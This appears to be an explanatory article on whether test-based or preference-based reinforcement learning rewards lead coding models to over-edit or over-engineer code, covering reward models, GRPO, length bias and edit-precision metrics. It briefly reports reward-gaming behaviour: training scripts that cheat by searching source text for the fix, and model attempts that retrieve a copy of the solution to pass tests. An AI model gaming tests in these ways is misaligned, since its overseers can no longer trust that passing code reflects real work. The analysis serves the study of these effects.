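# Do test-based or preference-based training rewards make coding models write bloated code?

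## How coding models are rewarded, and what counts as code bloat

A coding model is a large language model that writes and changes computer programs. The strong ones now mostly work as agents, which means a developer gives the model a request and a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history), and the model reads files, runs commands and edits code until it returns a result. The resulting code often works but is also often larger than the job required. One possible cause is how companies train these models.

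Models are first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text and code. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorts the later stages, called post-training, into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model to answer requests by imitating good answers. Preference fine-tuning moves it towards answers that people like, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style and of qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, uses tasks whose answers a program can check, and it suits code well because code can be run.

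In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this loop for a coding agent as sampling a problem, running a group of attempts at it, and updating the model based on the quality of the solutions. In a common setup, as Lambert explains, the algorithm applies a single score to every token of an attempt. This matters for bloat because if a successful attempt contains forty lines that did nothing, those lines become more probable along with the two that fixed the bug.

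### Rewards from preferences

A preference reward begins with pairs. A person, or another language model, reads one prompt and two answers to it and picks the better answer. Many such choices make a dataset of winners and losers, but RL needs a number for answers that nobody has compared with anything. A reward model supplies it. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one score, *r*. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

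$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the judges' choices, by minimizing −log sigmoid(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) averaged over the pairs. The reward model can then score any new answer, and RL trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

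That formula has no term for length or correctness, so both affect the score only through the data. If the judges tend to prefer longer answers, for good reasons or bad, a score that rises with length fits their choices better than one that doesn't, and RL can then exploit it by making answers longer. This tendency is called length bias, and researchers have documented it mostly in prose answers rather than code.

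Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes each preferred answer more probable and each rejected answer less probable, relative to the starting model. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so the model can still learn to favour longer answers if the pairs favour them.

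Some developers have a language model grade each output instead of comparing pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on training an open model, did this for code repairs because most of its tasks had no environment in which to run the code. This grade applies to code, but it is still a model's assessment and can have the same length bias.

### Rewards from tests

Programmers write tests: small programs that call the main program and check what comes back. A test-based reward runs them on the model's work. The hard part is getting tasks with trustworthy tests in large numbers, and the usual source is GitHub, the site where much of the world's open software lives. Contributors there propose changes as pull requests, which often link to an issue, a written report of the bug. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, turn these into training tasks roughly as follows:

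1. They take a pull request that links to an issue. The issue text becomes the problem statement.
2. A language model splits the change into a fix patch (the repair itself) and a test patch (the tests that came with it). Pull requests without tests drop out.
3. An agent puts the repository back in its buggy state, adds only the test patch, and writes a script that runs the tests. If the tests have no easy way to start, the agent may write new ones.
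4. The script runs twice. With the test patch alone it must fail, and with both patches it must pass. A script that gets either case wrong goes back to the agent for another try.
5. Another check rejects scripts that cheat, for example by searching the source text for the expected fix without executing anything.

The fourth step matters most, because failure before the fix shows that the tests detect the bug, and success afterwards shows that at least one solution exists. *MEnvAgent* (2026), a separate system for building such tasks, runs the same two checks. Chen and colleagues ended up with 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 repositories.

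During training, the model receives the problem statement and the buggy repository, without the fix. After it makes its changes, the script runs, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses the *SWE-Universe* tasks this way. The tests that decide the reward are often hidden tests, which the model cannot see while it works.

Many setups combine fail-to-pass tests, which the buggy code fails and the fix must pass, with pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the change and must still pass after it. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives partial credit equal to the fraction of target checks that pass, but gives zero reward if any pass-to-pass test breaks. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses software tasks with fail-to-pass tests in its coding-agent stage, with no credit for intermediate steps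 and no LLM judge (a language model that grades answers). Pass-to-pass tests penalize an unnecessary rewrite only if it breaks something.

The reward still has to become an update, and a popular method for that is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt *i* gets a score relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

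Here *G* is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose eight attempts produce two passes. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Now suppose one of the two passing patches changed two lines and the other changed sixty. Both score +1.73. If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean and the task contributes no push in any direction, however much the patches differ in size. (GRPO in its original form also has a length effect of its own, which comes from how it averages over tokens and has nothing to do with tests.)

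If developers add other terms to the reward, such as a style score, attempts that all pass the tests can still receive different rewards. When those differences are small, the group's standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies them. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives this as the reason for leaving the division out.

Developers also reward things other than passing tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, recommends test results as the main reward wherever code can run, with preferences in a supporting role. One method it describes, Posterior-GRPO, counts a preference reward only if the code passes its tests. Cursor trained Composer 2 with extra rewards for coding style and communication. So a commercial model has usually had both test-based and preference-based training, and its habits alone can't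 show which kind produced them. Finding out requires experiments that change one reward and hold the rest fixed.

### Four different lengths

A coding model can be verbose in at least four kinds of output: its reasoning (the text it produces for itself before it acts), its explanation (the message that tells the user what it did), the finished code, and the patch (the lines it added, removed or changed in existing code).

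The length of the finished code is easy to confuse with the size of the patch. A model that replaces a fifty-line function with a different fifty-line function doesn't change the program's length, but it gives a reviewer fifty new lines to check. Deleting dead code shortens the program but adds lines to the patch.

A bias in one of the four need not appear in another. The clearest evidence is in *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same nine-billion-parameter model twice, once on a test reward alone and once on a reward that also favours precise edits. Both versions came to reason at much greater length, up to the 4,096-token limit, but their patches averaged 11.9 edited lines under the test reward and 3.0 under the other. Long reasoning can therefore accompany small patches, though the experiment can't show whether one version would have reasoned longer than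 the other without the limit.

Reasoning can also add to the length of code. Cursor saw its model begin to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments during RL. But Kadam (2026), who reviewed 628 studies in *Beyond Passing Tests*, knows of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning produces verbose code. Findings that preference training lengthens chat answers, or that GRPO lengthens reasoning, are therefore at best a hint that these methods also lengthen code.

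### Over-editing and over-engineering

Code bloat here means code the task did not need, and it comes in two main forms. Over-editing is changing more existing code than a correct fix requires. Over-engineering is adding abstractions, options, checks or fallbacks that nobody asked for. Here is an invented function with a bug in its last line, which divides by one less than the number of values:

```python
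def average(values):
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        total += v
    return total / (len(values) - 1)
```

The smallest fix changes the last line to `return total / len(values)`. A model might return this instead:

```python
def average(values):
    if not values:
        return 0.0
    total = 0
    for value in values:
        total += value
    return total / len(values)
```

This version fixes the bug, but renaming `v` to `value` is over-editing, and the new check at the top is over-engineering. The check also changes behaviour, since an empty list now returns zero where the smallest fix would raise an error. Some programmers would welcome that change, but others would be annoyed to find it in a patch for something else. Both versions receive a reward of 1 unless a test covers the empty list.

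Edit precision is the share of edited lines that the repair needed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) introduced it, using programs with planted bugs so that the correct edits are known in advance. For each bug, the procedure starts from the known complete fix, swaps in the model's own edit for that bug, and runs the tests. If they pass, it searches for the smallest part of the model's edit that still repairs the bug. Those lines count as needed, with a tolerance of a line or two beyond the known fix because the metric is meant to catch rewrites, not slightly longer repairs. The total number of needed lines is then divided by the number of lines the model edited. In the invented example, the model added two lines and changed three, but only the change to the last line was needed, so edit precision is 1/5, or 20%.

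*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) calculates excess edit distance from the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the buggy function into the model's version. It divides that number by the token count of the longer of the two, then subtracts the same figure for the known smallest fix. If we count the visible tokens in the body of the example, the model's patch scores 12/24, or 0.50, and the smallest fix scores 4/22, or 0.18, so the excess is 0.32.

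Zhu and colleagues also report added cognitive complexity, a score that rises with branching and nesting, because a short patch can still make code harder to follow. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures edit cost, the number of line edits divided by the number of lines in the buggy program. It uses edit cost to define fix_p@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests with at most *p* times the edit cost of the known fix. The longer patch above has five times the minimum edit cost, so it fails even at *p* = 2, the loosest setting the paper reports.

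| Measure | Smallest fix | Longer patch |
|---|---|---|
| Edited lines | 1 | 5 |
| Edit precision | 100% | 20% |
| Excess edit distance | 0 | 0.32 |
| Edit cost | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Added cognitive complexity | 0 | 1 |

To measure the no-edit rate, Zhan and colleagues gave models 1,512 programs that were already correct, asked for a fix, and counted how often the models left the code unchanged. They also report a damage rate, the share of those programs that fail their tests after the model's attempted fix. The no-edit rate is a somewhat harsh measure, since asking for a fix implies that the code is broken, but developers do send such requests by mistake.

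Excess edit distance is accurate enough for comparing models, but less reliable for judging a single patch. When Zhu, Lim and Kan asked three experienced developers to compare pairs of working repairs, the measure agreed with the majority about which was easier to review in 94.8% of the cases where there was a majority. An audit of 100 repairs with high excess found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of the cases it could decide, and the rest were legitimate alternative fixes. There are also two more serious limits. An edit counts as needed only if the tests require it, so a sensible safety check that no test exercises counts as waste. And edit precision and excess edit distance both require a known fix, which exists for a planted bug but not for an open-ended request like "add a login page", where models have the most opportunity to over-engineer. Studies of that kind of work have to use cruder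 measures, such as comparison with a human's patch or the opinion of a judge.

Test-based rewards might avoid length bias, or they might produce another kind of bloat. A script that returns 1 or 0 gives no bonus for length, so it should not introduce the judges' bias toward length. But it gives no bonus for restraint either, and if big rewrites happen to pass more often than careful repairs, RL will make big rewrites more common. If test-based rewards prevent or reduce bloat, edits should stay small or shrink as the pass rate (the share of tasks on which the model's code passes) rises. If they cause bloat, the number of edited lines should rise with the pass rate, while edit precision and the no-edit rate fall.

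## Whether preference rewards favour longer code

A reward model can learn to favour longer answers even when nobody intends it to. In many preference datasets, the longer answer wins somewhat more than half the time, sometimes because it covers a case the shorter one missed and sometimes because the judge takes length as a sign of effort. The choices alone don't show which reason applied, and length is one of the easiest properties of a text to detect, so the reward model comes to use it as a proxy for quality.

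Here is an invented example. Two patches fix the same bug equally well, but one is 40 lines longer, and the reward model has picked up a bias of 0.02 points per line. The longer patch scores 0.8 points higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$P(\text{longer preferred}) = \text{sigmoid}(0.02 \times 40) = \text{sigmoid}(0.8) \approx 0.69$$

A patch one line longer than the alternative would have a 50.5% chance of being preferred, which nobody would notice. With a 40-line difference, the same bias would raise that chance to 69%.

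Training can push that figure much closer to certainty. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of training has an exact form:

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here π is the probability that the model writes answer *y*, and *r* is the score. If the starting model writes the two patches equally often, the trained model writes the longer one e^(0.8/β) times as often as the shorter one. When it writes one of the two, it writes the longer one 69% of the time with β = 1 (as before), 98% with β = 0.2, and almost always with β = 0.04. Real training stops well short of this ideal, so the formula shows only the direction of the pressure.

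GRPO can add to the effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which magnifies small differences. If half the attempts in a group are the short patch and half are the long one, and their scores differ only because of length, every long patch gets +1 and every short patch gets −1, even if the bias is a hundred times smaller. In most groups, real differences in quality will outweigh such a small bias. But as a model improves, more of its attempts should be about equally good, so length should account for more of the difference in their scores.

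### How much of the reward was length

The classic measurements concern prose. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used RL to train seven-billion-parameter models with three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites, with upvotes used in place of preferences. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each conversation, one of them under instructions to be worse.

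| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before and after RL | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

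The imbalance in the data is milder than the 69% in the invented example, yet the reward models' scores still depended heavily on length. Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length bands and measured how much scores rose within each band, to find out how much of the improvement came from length. On WebGPT, scores hardly rose within bands, and nearly all of the improvement came from answers moving into longer bands.

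The length-only reward in the last row was a control. It replaced the reward model with a formula:

$$R = 1 - \left| \frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1 \right|$$

The score depends only on an answer's length and peaks at a target *L*, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Training on it did about as well as training on the learned reward.

That result is easy to overread because LLM judges picked the winners, and Singhal and colleagues warn that those judges may themselves have a length bias. Longer answers also don't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the model with the learned reward. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. So RL on length, combined with the drift penalty, must have changed something besides length, and the experiment doesn't show what.

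To find out why the reward models depended so much on length, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confident the scores were on each training pair. On most pairs, the model never became confident either way. When it was confident and right, the longer answer was usually the preferred one, and most of its confident mistakes came from favouring the longer answer. The model seems to have learned to rely on length from a fairly small set of easy pairs.

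One fix they tried was to balance the data, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On RLCD this barely helped, and the correlation with length stayed at 0.62. On Stack it fell to about zero. RL then produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary RL answers 57% of the time. Stack is the nearest of the three to programming, so this is mildly encouraging: with technical questions there may be more for a reward model to learn than length. (The Stack answers also started close to the maximum length, which left little room for them to grow and probably makes the length effect look smaller than it was.)

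### Attempts to remove the bias

The obvious remedy is a length penalty, which subtracts from the score for every token. When Singhal and colleagues tried one, the reward failed to improve during training on two of their three datasets. Later methods try to remove length from the reward model itself. *ODIN* (Chen et al., 2024) gives the reward model two outputs, trains one to track length and the other to be independent of it, and discards the length output before RL. For models trained in repeated rounds on fresh preference pairs, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) proposes keeping the preferences from drifting. In its comparison, this shortened answers more than either a length penalty or a version of DPO with a length term did.

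Reward models have changed enough since 2023 that a given model may favour either longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several on school maths questions, where it's possible to pad or compress an answer and keep it correct. An older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, scored wordy answers higher, while state-of-the-art ones sometimes scored them lower. The paper's standard is that wordiness alone should never lift a wrong answer above a right one, though scores may otherwise vary with length. That seems a sensible standard for code rewards too, since some correct patches are long.

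A penalty that does shorten answers can still do damage elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO and a modern reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and repeated each setting with four random seeds. Between no penalty and the strongest one:

- mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended;
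- the confidence that the model stated in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84;
- accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41;
- accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same.

Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Without the length penalty, RL left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy where they had been in the base model, so the penalty caused the change. It probably did so by discouraging hedges, which take up words, while reward models respond to how confident an answer sounds. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, where suppressing one bias moves the pressure onto a correlated trait.

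Researchers could easily miss a length bias that remains after correction, because they mostly check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Over a whole set of chat answers, the average size of the correlation with length dropped from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, though, all four of the state-of-the-art reward models now scored longer answers lower. On school maths questions, all five models in the test ended up scoring longer answers higher. RL compares answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for training.

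Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a correction removes the bias. Their proof constructs four cases that differ only in the starting language model. The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same, so every benchmark score is identical. After training, one case is a clean success, one improves overall but shifts the bias, one shifts the bias without improving, and one overcorrects. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by optimizing against the corrected reward and measuring what happens to other traits as well as length. The paper surveys 30 published works on removing such biases, and none reported enough to show that it had succeeded in this sense.

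Their experiment used chat answers, so any claim about how a length penalty would affect code is a guess. The penalty could remove comments and input checks, as it removed hedges in prose, since they take up lines and a patch can often pass its tests without them. The model might also cram several statements onto one line. A smaller patch after debiasing would therefore be weak evidence of a better one.

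### From prose to code

A preference reward often gives one score to a coding model's whole reply, so a length bias could lengthen the explanation, the code or both, and evidence of length bias in prose can't show which.

The most direct evidence about code itself comes from a reward model trained on test results rather than anyone's preferences. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 52,574 training pairs, each containing a program that passed all its tests and one that failed at least one. The resulting model scores code without running it, and during RL it receives only the code, with the explanation removed.

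The reward model still tended to favour longer code. In 347 groups of attempts, the highest score went to a program that failed its tests. Those programs were 28% longer than the correct programs that scored highest in other groups, and they contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. In 166 groups, the lowest score went to a correct program, and those responses were about half as long as the incorrect responses that scored lowest in other groups. On a puzzle about swapping coloured balls, a short, correct program with no comments scored 3.9, while an incorrect one with explanatory comments scored 7.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a 97% probability of preferring the incorrect program.

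Some of the 28% may not be due to bias, because the comparison runs across different problems, and hard problems tend to need longer programs and produce more failures. The source of the bias is also unclear. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues started from an existing general-purpose reward model, which may already have had a length bias, or longer programs may have passed more often in the new pairs. Either way, a reward model can overrate long code even when its pairs come from test results, so the risk applies to learned scores in general and doesn't depend on judges who like long answers. The ranking errors alone don't show whether a model trained on those scores goes on to write longer code.

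### Where developers and LLM judges differ

Companies can collect preferences from developers or, much more cheaply, from LLM judges, but developers and LLM judges don't agree very well about code. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) used a framework they call TRACE to compare 13 automated judges with developers' real choices. The judges included general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, models trained specifically to judge, and two small reward models. The developers' choices came from about 500 pairs in each of three settings: completing code in an editor, asking for code in a chat, and instructing a model to edit selected code.

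The best judge in each setting agreed with developers 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance. Edits were the hardest setting, and the best judge there reached 56%, counting only the cases where it kept its choice after the two answers swapped places. The two reward models scored 47% and 46% on edits, slightly below chance. On a sample of 30 edits, the majority view of other annotators matched the original developer's choice only 67% of the time, so part of the judges' apparent error is ordinary disagreement about edits.

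TRACE builds a list of ten criteria for each setting, such as conciseness or error handling, and a language model marks which answer in each pair does better on each criterion. Separate logistic regressions then estimate how much weight each criterion carries in the developers' choices and in each judge's choices. The difference between the developers' weight and the judge's weight measures the misalignment on that criterion.

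In chat, the judges gave more weight than developers did to detailed explanations of code, which Mittal and colleagues summarize as judges preferring longer explanations where people prefer shorter ones. The difference was statistically detectable for four judges, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. It appeared even though their instructions told them to disregard length, so asking a judge to ignore length evidently isn't enough. If the judges that companies use in training behave the same way, their preferences would push models toward longer explanations, while developers' own choices would push them toward shorter ones.

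The results on edits are less clear, and they matter more here because an edit is code with hardly any explanation around it. In one example from the paper, the developer chose the edit with more comments and less error handling, while the LLM judge chose the one with more error handling and fewer comments. This is only one example, though it fits the idea that judges encourage over-engineering by rewarding fallbacks developers never wanted. None of the statistically significant judge-by-judge differences for edits concerned robustness or brevity. The closest were two isolated results, in which one of the small reward models overweighted careful handling of data types and errors, and a specialized judge overweighted modularity and abstraction.

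Mittal and colleagues conclude that judges undervalue clarity in edits. Their clarity criterion covers documentation and explicit names, so the finding implies that developers give more weight than the judges do to things that can add lines. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-70B both fit this pattern, but the specialized judge Skywork Critic differed strongly in the opposite direction. The edit results also call for caution because only six of the 130 comparisons (13 judges on ten criteria) reached significance at the 95% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. The chat results look more reliable, with 13 significant differences out of 130, four of them on the same criterion and in the same direction.

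The result of a completion task in the paper agrees with the clarity result. The developer picked the version with an explicit starting case, while five of the eight judges with a consistent choice picked the leaner one. So LLM judges don't uniformly prefer more code. They seem to reward detailed explanations and, at least sometimes, concise code.

### What developers prefer in the code itself

Human preferences might favour longer code even when no LLM judge is involved. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 programming experts to rate 2,944 pairs of Python snippets. The snippets in each pair solve the same problem and differ mainly in one of four qualities: commenting, modularity, computational complexity or readability. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the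 second), with no neutral option.

Commenting and modularity bear most directly on bloat, because a programmer can add comments or split code into more functions without changing what the program does. For both qualities, the researchers took existing code that scored low, had a language model write a high-scoring version, and reviewed the results by hand. In the commenting pairs, the share of lines that were comments differed by 26 percentage points on average, which would have been hard to miss.

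The experts disagreed widely. Two experts rating the same pair differed by an average of 1.93 points on commenting pairs and 1.81 on modularity pairs. Two people choosing numbers from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 on average. The experts could still lean towards one version overall, but one expert's view of comments is a poor guide to another's. A reward model trained on such choices would learn some average of them, and whether that average favoured longer code would depend a good deal on who the company asked.

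The language models in the study had a different problem: their choices didn't match their stated preferences. Mokhova and colleagues asked each model to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and separately between the two snippets themselves. The choices matched in 25% of cases for GPT-5 mini, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash. Random choice would give 50%, so these models tended to pick the snippet that contradicted their stated preference. An LLM judge with a stated preference for concise code may therefore reward something else when it sees the code.

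GPT-5 mini's ratings had roughly the same spread as the experts' across the whole dataset, but on individual pairs they missed the experts' average by 1.85 points. Preference training uses individual pairs, so a judge whose ratings match the experts' overall can still reward the wrong response in particular pairs.

### The missing experiment

Length bias in preference rewards is well established for prose, and the ranking errors in *CodeScaler* suggest that it can affect scores for code. It is still conjecture that this bias makes models write bloated code. Kadam, who reviewed studies up to October 2026, calls preference training a plausible contributor to verbose code but notes that the work on length bias did not examine code quality directly. The same bias could distort LLM judges' readability scores, so a researcher who used such a judge to check for bloat might miss it.

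To test whether length bias causes code bloat, researchers could take a reward model with a known length bias and train two copies of the same base model on the same coding tasks, one using the original scores and the other using scores with the length effect removed. They would compare the number of edited lines among patches that pass the same tests, and report the length of the explanations separately. If patches grew only under the original scores, length bias would be a cause of the bloat. Researchers would also need to track comments, error handling and performance on tests that neither copy had trained on, because a correction that merely moved the bias elsewhere could also reduce the line count.

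## What a test-based reward sees and what it ignores

*The Verification Horizon* points out that a test-based reward depends only on the final state of the repository. The size of the change affects the reward only if it alters behaviour that a test checks. Unlike a reward model, a test script can't learn a length bias.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the same bug:

| Attempt | Lines changed | Tests | Reward | GRPO score |
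|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | pass | 1 | +1 |
| B | 60 | pass | 1 | +1 |
| C | 4 | fail | 0 | −1 |
| D | 25 | fail | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each pass scores (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1. For any two attempts *a* and *b* in a group, the difference in score is

$$A_a - A_b = \frac{r_a - r_b}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Two patches that both pass the tests get the same reward, whatever their size. The hypothetical reward model, with its bias of 0.02 points per line, would instead score B 1.18 points higher than A, which corresponds to a 76% chance of preferring B.

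The ideal result of training with a drift penalty is just as indifferent. The factor e^(r/β) is the same for every passing patch, so it cancels:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{trained}}(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)}$$

If the starting model writes B three times as often as A, the trained model does too. A test-based reward therefore removes the direct incentive to write longer code but doesn't penalize length.

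Average patch size can still change during training because failing patches become rarer. The four patches in the table average 22.5 lines, while the two that pass average 30.5. A model that learned to write only A and B, equally often, would produce larger patches on average even though training never favoured B over A. If the failing patches had been larger than the passing ones, the average would have fallen. A study of edit size therefore needs to report passing patches separately.

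Some developers consider it a defect that test-based rewards treat all passing attempts the same. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a method that grades the attempts in a group against each other and gives the better passing attempts more of the credit, without changing the total. In the paper's experiments with a 310-billion-parameter model, coding performance improved and the agent used fewer turns and tokens.

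### How bloat could still grow

A test reward reinforces any behavior that tends to accompany passing the tests. When the Qwen Team audited one of its own models for *The Verification Horizon*, attempts that retrieved a copy of the solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. The reward would also reinforce larger patches if they passed more often. Whether they do has to be measured, and the arguments that follow are hypotheses.

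The simplest possibility is drift. Nothing in the reward pulls passing patches back towards a small size, so if a training run happens to sample more long passes than short ones, the model moves towards long ones. The update can then lock the change in. Imagine that each possible patch *i* has its own adjustable number, and that a softmax (a formula that turns numbers into probabilities) gives the patch's probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. Ordinary gradient ascent changes that number in proportion to

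$$p_i \, (r_i - J)$$

where *J* is the pass rate. If the model writes a long passing patch 40% of the time, a short passing patch 20% of the time and a failing patch otherwise, then *J* is 0.6. The long patch gets a push of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the short one 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Their rewards are equal, but the commoner patch extends its lead. (A drift penalty would bring the ratio back eventually, if training ran for long enough.)

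This kind of drift should enlarge patches in some runs and shrink them in others. The main exception is a patch that is already as small as possible, which can only grow. Chance is therefore a poor explanation if models that start with large patches end up with larger ones in run after run.

Rewriting a function may also be an easier way to pass than finding the fault. A one-line repair requires the model to work out which line is wrong. If the function is short and its purpose is clear, the model can rewrite it without finding the fault. If the model finds the fault half the time and, when it does, repairs it correctly 90% of the time, its pass rate is 45%. If a rewrite passes 55% of the time, RL will favour the rewrite. This is more plausible for self-contained programming exercises than for a large repository, where old code often handles undocumented cases.

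The available evidence is slightly against the idea that larger edits are more likely to pass. Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per task from two models before RL and measured the correlation between smaller edits and passing. It averaged 0.13 for the four-billion-parameter model and 0.14 for the nine-billion one, so small edits passed a little more often, but edit size explained only about 2% of the variation. Each bug was confined to a single line, which favours small repairs, and an average could hide a subset of hard tasks where rewriting helps. Edits also grew when the same researchers trained on tests alone, so the correlation before training doesn't rule the idea out. If the idea is right, rewrites should become most common on tasks where the fault is hard to locate.

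The third argument is that extra checks and fallbacks can help a model pass hidden tests. The model can't see what these tests cover, and the problem statement isn't always a reliable guide. *The Verification Horizon* describes tasks whose tests check something unrelated to the instructions, or even require a typo from the original code. An extra check or fallback may happen to satisfy a requirement that the instructions left out.

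Suppose a plain patch passes the hidden tests with probability 0.60, and the same patch with a ten-line fallback for missing input passes with probability 0.65, because a few test suites include missing input. These are also the expected rewards, since the reward doesn't penalize extra lines. If the model writes both versions equally often before training and can't tell in advance which tests it faces, the ideal trained model writes the version with the fallback e^(0.05/β) times as often as the plain one, where β is the strength of the drift penalty. The version with the fallback then appears 51% of the time with β = 1, 56% with β = 0.2 and 78% with β = 0.04. Without a drift penalty, its share can approach 100%. A penalty of more than 0.005 points per line would make the trained model favor the plain patch.

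When a task's tests include missing input, the fallback is needed code, at least by the standard of the tests. The bloat comes from the model's habit of adding the same fallback to the many tasks where it makes no difference. A fallback can also make the program fail a test, if the test requires an error on bad input and the fallback quietly returns a default value. And a generic check can't satisfy a test that requires a particular misspelling. So the 0.05 advantage could be smaller in practice, or negative.

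Researchers could check this fairly directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and letting only one of them read the tests. If insurance is an important cause of bloat, the copy that can't see the tests should add more checks and fallbacks. (The other copy might learn to write code that handles only the tested cases, so its patches would need a second set of tests.)

### What pushes the other way

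Existing tests indirectly penalize large patches. Suppose each unneeded line has a 0.2% chance of breaking a pass-to-pass test. The 59 extra lines in attempt B would then have an 11% chance of causing a failure. The ten-line fallback would have only a 2% chance, which would reduce its pass probability from 0.65 to about 0.64, still higher than 0.60. So pass-to-pass tests discourage sprawling rewrites more than small additions. This effect depends on the repository having good tests, and it should weaken as models improve, because a stronger model can rewrite more code without breaking it.

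Limits on output length may also help reduce bloat. An attempt that reaches the limit before finishing the repair will usually fail, if the developers count it. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes keeping such attempts in training and cites an earlier study in which leaving them out made output grow too quickly. But these limits cover everything the model reads and writes, so even a large patch uses little of the allowance. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes fine-tuning with up to 202,752 tokens of context. At ten tokens per line, 59 unneeded lines would take up about 0.3% of that.

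Some developers add an explicit length penalty to the test reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on another open model, mentions one for reasoning and agent tasks. Cursor gives the formula for its own:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here *x* is a weighted total of thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool output, the final message, and the numbers of calls and turns, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. Agents edit files through tool calls, so extra code adds to *x*. Each additional unit of *x* adds (1 + *kx*)^(−*q*) to the penalty, an amount that shrinks as the session gets longer. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, a unit adds 1 at the beginning and 0.1 once *x* reaches 99. Cursor chose this shape to make the model quick on easy requests while letting it think longer on hard ones. As a side effect, the same sixty lines add much less to the penalty in a long session than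 in a short one.

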